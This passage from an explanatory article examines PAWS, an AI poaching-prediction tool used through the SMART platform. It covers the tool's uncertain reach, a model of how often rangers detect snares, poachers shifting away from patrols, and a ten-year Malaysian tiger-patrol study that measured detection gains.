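WWF reported in 2025 that SMART projects monitor more than 1,500 places around the world. A park can use SMART for years without opening PAWS, the prediction tool, so this figure doesn't measure the reach of PAWS, although it is sometimes read that way. Kong and colleagues, several of whom work in the Harvard group behind PAWS, say the tool reached parks through SMART but don't say how many use it. SMART is merging with a rival program, EarthRanger, according to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026), and it isn't clear what will happen to PAWS in the combined product.

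Researchers still test new methods mostly on old records. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses the kind of model behind AI image generators to represent a wider range of poacher behaviour, and plans patrols that should still work when the prediction is wrong. Its tests used artificial data and past poaching records. Kong and colleagues' newest predictor improved on earlier methods by 7.0% and 10.2% on records from the two Ugandan parks, and field pilots are still at the planning stage.

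### Snares that nobody finds

Kong and colleagues also try to separate where poachers go from where rangers notice them. If r is the probability of poaching in a square during a month, and pⱼ is the probability that visit j would detect it, the rangers find something with probability

r [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…].

Suppose r is 50% and each visit has a 30% chance of finding a snare that is there. After two visits that find nothing, the probability of poaching in the square is still 33%. A system that treats the square as safe will be wrong a third of the time, and if rangers then stay away, they will collect no new records to correct the error.

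The formula helps if the detection probabilities are right, but nobody can check them without a list of the snares that rangers missed. Kong and colleagues have to score their method on whether it predicts what rangers find, and the field tests had the same limitation. If poachers in the low-risk parts of Srepok were better at hiding their snares, the results would have looked just as good.

### Poachers who move

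The other limit, which also affected Kar and colleagues' players, is that poachers may go somewhere else once rangers start to patrol the predicted hotspots. Xu and several co-authors looked for this in past records. Mongabay reported in 2020 that they had found that more patrolling deterred poachers from an area but could push them into neighbouring areas. Xu told Mongabay that pushing poachers elsewhere may be acceptable if the most valuable animals are in the protected area.

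This finding makes success harder to define. The route planner in PAWS gives rangers a point for each attack they detect, so a patrol that scared every poacher out of the park would score zero. If rangers find fewer snares, poachers may have given up, moved elsewhere or got better at hiding their snares.

No published field test of PAWS ran long enough to tell these apart. In Murchison Falls, the share of high-risk squares with signs of poaching rose from 33% in the first two months to 47% in the next three, and at Srepok it stayed at about a third. Poachers evidently hadn't left the high-risk areas, but the seasons were changing, and at Srepok the researchers had made new predictions for the second half. Measuring the response would take years, because it would mean following the same areas and their neighbours through several changes of patrol plan, and rangers typically make new plans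 about every three months. Poachers also have other ways to adapt. Mongabay's *Tech alone won't stop poaching, but it's changing how rangers work* (2025) reports that they increasingly use technology to avoid patrols.

A project in Malaysia did last long enough, though it used a different method. *Catching needles in haystacks* (Pickles, 2026) describes ten years of patrols in 1,200 square kilometres of mountain forest that is important for tigers. The planners chose patrol routes based on what they knew of how poachers use the terrain, and tracked how long it had been since rangers last walked each one. The share of active poaching incursions that rangers detected rose from 16% to 50%, with no increase in the number of teams. Their success rate in finding poachers' camps rose from 20% to 56%.

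This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the poachers or in the rangers' experience could account for some of the improvement. The higher detection rate also doesn't show whether poachers moved in response to the patrols. But the method relies on the limited number of practical routes for carrying equipment through steep forest, which poachers can't easily change. Pickles notes that few patrol-planning methods have yet been both used in practice and measured for results.
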